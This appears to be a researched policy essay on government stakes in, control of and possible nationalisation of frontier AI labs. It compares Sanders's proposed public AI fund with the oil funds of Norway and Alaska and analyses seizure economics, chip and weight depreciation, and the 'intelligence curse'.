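The administration's model for such deals is Intel. According to Tom's Hardware, the government took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker in August 2025 by converting grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip production, into shares at $20.47 each. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400 percent. The AI labs have no such grants to convert, so Axios expects a deal to need an act of Congress. OpenAI would also have to fit the government into an unusual structure in which a nonprofit foundation owns 26 percent of the company and legally controls it, according to The Next Web (2026).

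As far as is known, neither idea had led to a public agreement by early December. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found that the White House had released no details as of July. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reported in October that progressives were also considering how to use government stakes for their own goals, looking ahead to the 2028 election.

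### The comparison with Norway and Alaska

Sanders presents his proposed fund as a successor to the funds of Norway and Alaska. Like them, it would pay for public benefits out of invested wealth, but it would acquire and invest that wealth differently.

| Fund | Source of the money | What it holds | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | The state's income from oil and gas, through taxes and its own stakes | Shares in thousands of foreign companies, bonds and property | Yearly transfers to the national budget |
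| Alaska | At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties | A mix of shares, bonds, property and other assets | A yearly dividend for residents and money for the state budget |
| Sanders bill | Half the stock of large AI companies | At first, only AI stock | 5 percent of the fund's value each year |

Norway and Alaska turn income from a single, exhaustible resource into a broad portfolio. Norway's fund invests only abroad, so a slump in the Norwegian economy need not reduce the fund's value. Alaska's dividend has still varied widely, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to Sanders's bill.

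His own fund would begin with all its wealth in one industry. His office argues that if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the federal government, will bear the losses. The public would have paid nothing for the shares but would own half of them, so if they fell by half, a payment of $1,000 would shrink to $500. People who hold ordinary shares would also lose money. Eight large technology companies make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

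There is a good argument for accepting this risk. If AI takes over many jobs and the profits go to its owners, AI stock will rise just as workers need another income. A fund spread across the world economy would offer weaker protection against that outcome, though it would do better if the AI boom collapsed.

The commission could reduce the risk by gradually selling AI stock and buying other assets, as the bill seems to allow. But it would give up a vote with every share it sold, so it should sell only if the fund is meant to provide steady income rather than to control AI companies. OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund prioritizes income. The fund would invest in companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

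### The claim from shared knowledge

A state that owns oil does not need to explain why it should be paid for it. Sanders has to explain why the public has a claim on AI companies, and his bill calls AI a "public resource" built from humanity's books, art, code, research and conversations. His argument runs as follows:

1. Companies trained AI on humanity's shared knowledge.
2. Whoever makes something valuable from a common stock owes part of the value to the public.
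3. The public may therefore claim a share of the companies.

AI models learned from an enormous body of human work, much of it under copyright and owned by particular people rather than the public. If companies used that work without permission, as the bill alleges, they may owe the owners money, but an equal payment to every American would give a novelist no more than someone who has never published anything. Supporters can reply that nobody can trace a model's earnings to individual texts, so a general payment is the best available approximation.

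Knowledge was also only one source of the companies' value. Rival developers have had access to much of the same public text, and differences in chips, engineering and investment explain much of why some succeeded and others failed. This is compatible with Sanders's argument, since he claims only part of the value for the public, but nothing in the argument supports a share of 50 percent over one of 5 percent.

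The argument that those who use a common stock of knowledge owe the public something may apply too broadly. Engineers and novelists also draw on inherited knowledge, and no government takes half their business in return. Knowledge also differs from oil in that using it does not deplete it. A defender might answer that AI, unlike earlier uses of knowledge, can replace the people whose work it learned from. That is a stronger reason to compensate them, but it rests on the harm to workers and would apply equally to a machine that replaced them without having learned from anyone.

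Even if the companies owe the public something, they could pay it through ordinary taxes. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, responded to OpenAI's offer with "JUST. TAX. THEM." In a Senate speech quoted by Thomson Reuters, Sanders said he prefers stock because he considers it far more valuable than the companies' profits. Stock gives the public a claim on future profits that investors already expect. A profits tax would also collect from those profits, but only as they arrive, and a later Congress could cut the tax.

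The argument is weakest on who should be paid. The UN's 1962 resolution gives each people a right to the resources in its own territory, so it is clear who owns oil, but training data came from all over the world. If humanity as a whole has a claim on AI, Americans are entitled to about 4 percent of it by population, yet Sanders's fund would spend everything in the United States. The United States can take the money because each government may tax the companies in its jurisdiction and no world body exists to collect for everyone, but that does not explain why an Indonesian writer whose work helped train the same model should get nothing.

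### Control without ownership

Soft nationalization means increasing state control over a company that remains privately owned. In an early account from 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the US government was more likely to tighten its control over AI labs gradually than to take them over. Two disputes in 2026 fit their forecast.

Early in the year, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which already ran on classified government systems. Anthropic supported lawful national-security uses except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon resisted those limits. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* interprets the dispute as a contest over who sets the limits. A military that depends on a model will not want its supplier to have a veto, but without one the company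 can no longer promise how its model will behave.

The June restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concerned the release of models, and it cut off British firms overnight. The government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it published no evidence. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted officials to the problem. Anthropic maintained the problem was limited and did not justify a broad restriction. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

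Within days, the government thus gained the same power to stop a model that Sanders hopes to gain through shareholder votes. It had no settled procedure for using that power, and it was unclear which officials had the authority to use it. Sanders's commission would at least have to publish its votes every quarter.

An executive order issued in June rejects licensing for frontier models and creates a voluntary process for labs to give the government access to them for 30 days before release. Several AI executives reportedly now believe that officials expect early access even though the order calls it voluntary.

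The Cairo Review expects government control to grow in stages. The government would begin with reporting and testing, then set conditions on training and release, and then bring labs into classified work with priority access to chips and power. It would consider seizure only if these measures failed or there was a crisis, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a dangerous training run that officials discovered too late. Much of the evidence for this forecast comes from a few months of improvised decisions, and the end of the Fable 5 restriction shows that control can also loosen.

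China's government has less need to seize AI companies because it has stronger tools for controlling them. It can steer private labs through model registration, security reviews, data rules, state contracts and the allocation of computing power. It also invests directly. Among Chinese AI firms that had received both government and private venture capital, 71 percent had received the government money first, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service. These investments often give the government a say in the company's decisions.

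Beijing also has a reason not to nationalize its AI labs. The best ones depend on freedom to experiment and on engineers who could leave, and a lab that answered mainly to officials might fall behind even with more chips. The Cairo Review therefore predicts that the Chinese government will keep adding controls on private labs without changing who owns them.

### What a takeover would cost

Full ownership would give the American government both income and control, but the government would have to pay the companies' owners. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and courts normally set it at market value. A president would also need authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without that authority, even during the Korean War.

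Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed that day 17 percent above the offer price. The closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). By 4 December the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). That implies a value of roughly $2.2 trillion for Anthropic alone, more than two-fifths of federal revenue in fiscal 2025.

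Sanders's bill would take half of Anthropic, worth about $1.1 trillion, and pay its owners nothing. The bill's legality depends partly on whether courts accept it as a tax, because taxes generally do not require compensation. Shareholders could argue that taking half of a company is a seizure rather than a tax. They could also argue that it is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The Congressional Research Service says the companies or their shareholders may challenge the law.

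A takeover would be much cheaper after a collapse. Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) have discussed public takeover as a response to market failure. In one American precedent, the government came out of General Motors' 2009 bankruptcy with about 61 percent of the carmaker and sold its last shares in 2013. But a government that waits for a crash gets no control while AI companies are at their most powerful, and may have to rescue a business nobody else wants.

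Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, objects to state control at any price because he considers state-controlled AI a danger in itself. The Pentagon dispute gives this objection some force. Anthropic, as a private company, was able to set its two limits. If the government owned the lab, officials could remove them, and only Congress, the courts or the staff would be in a position to object. Sanders's bill would let the president remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but the Supreme Court has narrowed such protections in recent years. Compensation would go to shareholders and would not oblige researchers to stay.

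## Where the comparison with oil holds and where it fails

The comparison with oil holds for some of an AI company's assets and fails for others. A seized oil field stays where it is, its oil keeps for decades in the ground, and the government needs only to hire engineers to run it. A government that took over an AI company would get its chips, data centers and model weights, but might lose its staff.

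| Asset | Movable? | Keeps its value? | Storable? | Copyable? | Works without the people who built it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil field | No | Mostly, though prices swing | Yes, in the ground | No | Yes, with hired engineers |
| Chips | Yes | No, rents usually fall each year | The chip is, its computing time is not | Only by a few manufacturers | Yes, with skilled operators |
| Data center buildings and power supply | No | For 20 years or more | No, unused capacity is lost | Only by building another | Yes |
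| Weights | Yes, as a file | No, rivals catch up within about a year | Yes | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes to run them, no to improve them |
| Staff | Yes, by their own choice | Only while they keep working at the frontier | No | Slowly, by training others | Does not apply |

### Chips last, but their rents fall

Investors disagree about how long an AI chip lasts. Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, estimates that the largest technology companies will understate the cost of aging equipment by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says that software keeps old hardware productive. Both could be right. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs.

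The hardware is durable. According to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026), Google switched off its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after the model's launch. On one American research cluster, operators replaced fewer than 1 percent of their A100 and H100 chips a year. But rental prices have fallen. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and by 2026 the price was between $1.02 and $1.58, a decline of about 18 percent a year. Resale prices have dropped further. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found used A100s selling for 84 percent less than at their release in 2020, and the older V100 for 99 percent less.

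A shortage can stop chips from losing value for a while, much as an oil shock raises the value of an old oil field. The hourly rent for an H100 fell from more than $8 in 2023 to near $2 by December 2025. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) took this as a sign of weak demand for older chips. But rates for one-year contracts had already reached their low of $1.70 in October 2025, and they rose to $2.35 by March 2026 as demand for AI outran the supply of chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

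Timing matters more for chips than for oil. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in 2023 would earn about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two. A state that left the chip idle for those two years would lose half of its potential earnings, whereas it could still sell oil it had left in the ground. An investor who recovers the cost of a chip this quickly also has less to fear from a later seizure than an oil company whose field takes decades to pay off.

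Unlike oil fields, chips can also be moved to another country. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

### Data centers and power plants

Data center buildings are the closest match to oil. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and its owner cannot move the site, the cooling or the power supply. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that engineers at Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, expect the cooling system to last 20 years and the power equipment 25, but use chips intensively for only five or six.

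Once a company has built such a site, the host government can raise its taxes or electricity prices, or demand computing time, as the obsolescing bargain predicts. It could also take the site. The blogger jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab for a few years, expects in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a government could hand seized gas turbines or a whole data center to a more cooperative lab within weeks, if that lab had the skill to use them. New chip orders, by contrast, take months or years.

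But the host's leverage is limited because servers, which make up 60 percent of the cost of owning a data center, need replacing. Each time the chips age, the owner can decide whether to buy new ones, and the host needs the owner again. The obsolescing bargain model fit high-technology manufacturing poorly for much the same reason.

AI companies are nevertheless becoming more exposed. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. Part of that is for dedicated infrastructure of its own, and local governments will gain bargaining power as the company spends money on these sites.

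The few suppliers that dominate chip production give their governments leverage like that of oil states, but these suppliers dominate because of their know-how and equipment rather than geology. Rivals may eventually learn to compete with them, and an invader who captured a factory might be unable to run it.

### Weights are easy to copy and soon outdated

A barrel of oil can have only one owner at a time, but a model's weights are a file, so a government can take a copy without buying or seizing the lab, and the company still has a working model. Exclusive control is hard, because the government would have to find every other copy, including any that the company or a thief had stored abroad.

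Weights do not decay, but their market value falls quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests had fallen about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives an example from a test of PhD-level science. The cost of getting 75 percent of the questions right fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent in less than 18 months.

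They warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for, and other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual price declines ranging from 3-fold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Even the slowest of these is much faster than the fall in chip rents.

A government that held year-old model weights might have little that its rivals could not download for free. The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have adopted Chinese models, according to a congressional report described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November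 2026).

A seized model would still do everything it did when new, and jhallard notes that armies often prefer a reliable system to the newest one. In cyberwarfare, though, a small lead in capability can decide the outcome, so the seized model would soon be inadequate there.

### Why a lab's profit is mostly a quasi-rent

The owner of an oil field earns rent when the oil is naturally easy to reach and therefore cheap to extract. A government can tax away nearly all of that rent and the oil will still flow. A frontier lab mostly earns a quasi-rent, a temporary return above running costs that comes from investment or innovation and shrinks with competition. For a few months its model can do what no other model can, and customers pay extra for it until rivals catch up. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of performance falls 66 percent a quarter at first but only 32 percent a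 quarter two years later. They suggest that the early decline may be faster because this premium is disappearing.

If a government taxed away the whole quasi-rent, the current model would keep running, but the lab could not pay for the next one. Anthropic's accounts show that much of its income goes into staying ahead. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but made an operating loss of $567 million. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion. Price cuts and discounts reduced its quarter-on-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million.

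Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, expected lab profits to last. They estimated in May that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38 percent to over 70 percent within the year. They argued that open models were still noticeably worse at real work, and that computing power was too scarce for any lab to serve the whole market and undercut the others. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, adds that frontier labs keep cutting the cost of running their own models, so cheap open models threaten them less than it seems.

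Anthropic's next two quarters only partly fit this forecast. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but a loss in the third, mainly because computing power bought at short notice cost much more than computing power under long contracts. The scarcity of computing power protected Anthropic's prices but also raised its costs, so part of the gain from scarcity went to the owners of chips.

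The largest profits are still further up the supply chain. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Memory makers have also done well. Nishball and colleagues found that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, and thought that Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC could have charged more than they did. A government that wanted revenue from AI would do better to tax chips than to seize a lab. Nvidia's profit is also partly a quasi-rent, because it depends on designing a better chip every year or two, but fewer rivals are competing it away.

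### What coercion could do to a lab

Oil states that lacked engineers could hire them, because the methods for running a field were well known. According to jhallard, nobody has a recipe for building a frontier model. Success depends on unwritten skills and judgment, and often on luck. A few researchers can decide whether a lab leads or falls behind, and in California they can move to a competitor at will. Many are already rich and care more about the lab's mission than about another million dollars. Meta offered some recruits tens of millions of dollars but still had not caught up with the leading labs when jhallard wrote.

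A lead also feeds on itself. The best model attracts users, whose activity provides data and revenue for training the next one. It also helps the lab's own programmers work faster. In jhallard's view coercion would throw this process into reverse, and he imagines how it might happen to Anthropic:

1. The government demands a current model without the company's restrictions. It gets one, but within a quarter other models are better.
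2. It demands the newest model, which refuses some military tasks because of how Anthropic trained it.
3. It forces Anthropic to retrain the model. The work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four senior researchers leave.
4. Investors start to worry about political risk, and the lab struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered.
5. The government rescues the lab in return for board seats. Security clearances and reporting rules slow the work, customers leave, and the government ends up in control of a lab that has lost its lead.

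The scenario is invented, but it starts from a real dispute. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to change Anthropic's terms, and then designated the company a supply chain risk. So far, events have not followed the predicted spiral. Despite that dispute and the June order on its most powerful models, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 47 percent over the summer, and investors bought into its public offering in November.

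jhallard also predicted that merely putting nationalization on the table would make investors mark down the whole industry. Sanders put it there in June without any such effect on Anthropic's offering, although investors may simply have expected his bill to fail. The year's events suggest that a lab can survive limited pressure. They say little about forced retraining or a takeover, since neither happened.

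### The seizure example with an asset that loses value

Suppose the asset in the earlier oil example is instead a frontier lab that stops improving once the state seizes it. If the state leaves the lab alone, the lab keeps building new models and pays 80 a year, as under the oil contract. If the state seizes it, the yearly yield starts at 70, as in the oil case, but then halves each year, to 35, then 17.5 and so on. The price again triples for one year, and the discount rate is again 10 percent.

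| Year | Income under the contract | Income after seizure | Difference | Difference, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of seizure | 80 | 210 | +130 | +130 |
| 1 | 80 | 35 | −45 | −40.9 |
| 2 | 80 | 17.5 | −62.5 | −51.7 |
| 3 | 80 | 8.75 | −71.25 | −53.5 |
| All later years | 80 a year | Halves each year | Approaches −80 a year | −595.6 |

By seizing the lab, the state gains 130 at once but forgoes about 742 in present value, compared with only 100 for the oil field. Seizure for revenue therefore no longer pays, and prices would have to rise almost twelvefold for one year for the state to break even.

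The exact rate of decline matters little. If the yield fell by only 18 percent a year, as A100 rents did, the state would still forgo about 595. Most of the loss is the 80 a year that a working lab would have paid, so the result depends on how long the lab would have stayed competitive. Seizure would be profitable if the state expected the lab to pay for only two more years and then fail, but not if it expected three or more years of payments.

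*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) offers a formal reason to expect a steep decline in a lab that stops improving. In its model, an AI system loses value each year according to

depreciation = a + b × (speed of the frontier) + c × (gap behind the leader)

where *a* covers wear and upkeep. A lab at the frontier has no gap. A lab that stood still would fall further behind each year, so its depreciation would speed up, and its value could drop to zero.

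A government that wants control rather than money may accept all these losses. It might need a model for its armed forces, or it might want to stop a dangerous training run, which it can do by closing the lab and needs no researchers to do. Denying a capability to everyone else is harder, because a government cannot recall open weights that people around the world have already downloaded.

The staff might also stay if a government offered high pay, appealed to patriotism or threatened the visas on which many researchers depend. Revenue should be enough to cover high pay, since Anthropic was earning about $14 million per employee in May 2026. Getting researchers to work as hard would be more difficult. jhallard observes that a government can replace a chief executive but cannot make a researcher work 80 hours a week.

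His own strongest counterargument is that labs may come to depend less on their staff as AI does more of the research. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is fragile. If 15 executives could run it with automated research, it would look more like a defense contractor, which governments know how to manage. A patient government could wait for this change before taking control, and so avoid wrecking the lab. This is an inference from current trends, and no one knows whether AI can replace the most important researchers. If AI did replace them and the state could keep the yearly yield at 70, the later losses would shrink from 742 to 100, and seizure would be worthwhile again, as it was with oil.

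### Could AI income create rentier states?

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued that AI could make diversified economies depend as little on taxing their citizens as rentier states do. They called this the "intelligence curse." Their argument has four steps:

1. AI and robots learn to do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people.
2. A few companies and states control these systems, because building them takes immense capital.
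3. Governments come to collect most of their revenue from AI companies and the businesses that use AI, and little from workers.
4. Governments then have less reason to pay for schools and other public services, and citizens without economic power cannot make them do so.

Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than that of oil, because oil eventually runs out and still takes workers to extract. They suggest that a rise in corporate taxes' share of government revenue toward the share oil provides in Norway or Saudi Arabia would be a sign that the curse was taking hold. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar concentration of wealth that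 breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with severe consequences.

The second step is doubtful as long as competition keeps driving AI prices down, because most of the benefit then goes to users and labs earn no large, lasting income that could fund a state. But Nvidia's profits show that the income can go to other companies in the supply chain. Cheap AI could also replace workers even if nobody earned a rent from it, so competition among labs would not protect wages.

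The fourth step relies on a pattern that is inconsistent even among oil states. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services and cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the contrast to how much each ruler feared revolt. Drago and Laine reply that surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that fear.

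Democracies that had strong institutions before they found oil largely avoided the political damage, and Norway is the best-known example. But Norwegians kept their jobs and paid taxes on their wages after the oil arrived, so their experience cannot show whether a democracy would survive the loss of most paid work. Voters would keep their formal power over the government, but it is unclear whether that would be enough if they could no longer withhold their labor or taxes.

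Most countries would face a different problem, because they import their AI. If it replaced their workers, they would lose taxes on wages while the profits went to companies abroad. They would be more like a country that has to import all its oil than like Saudi Arabia.
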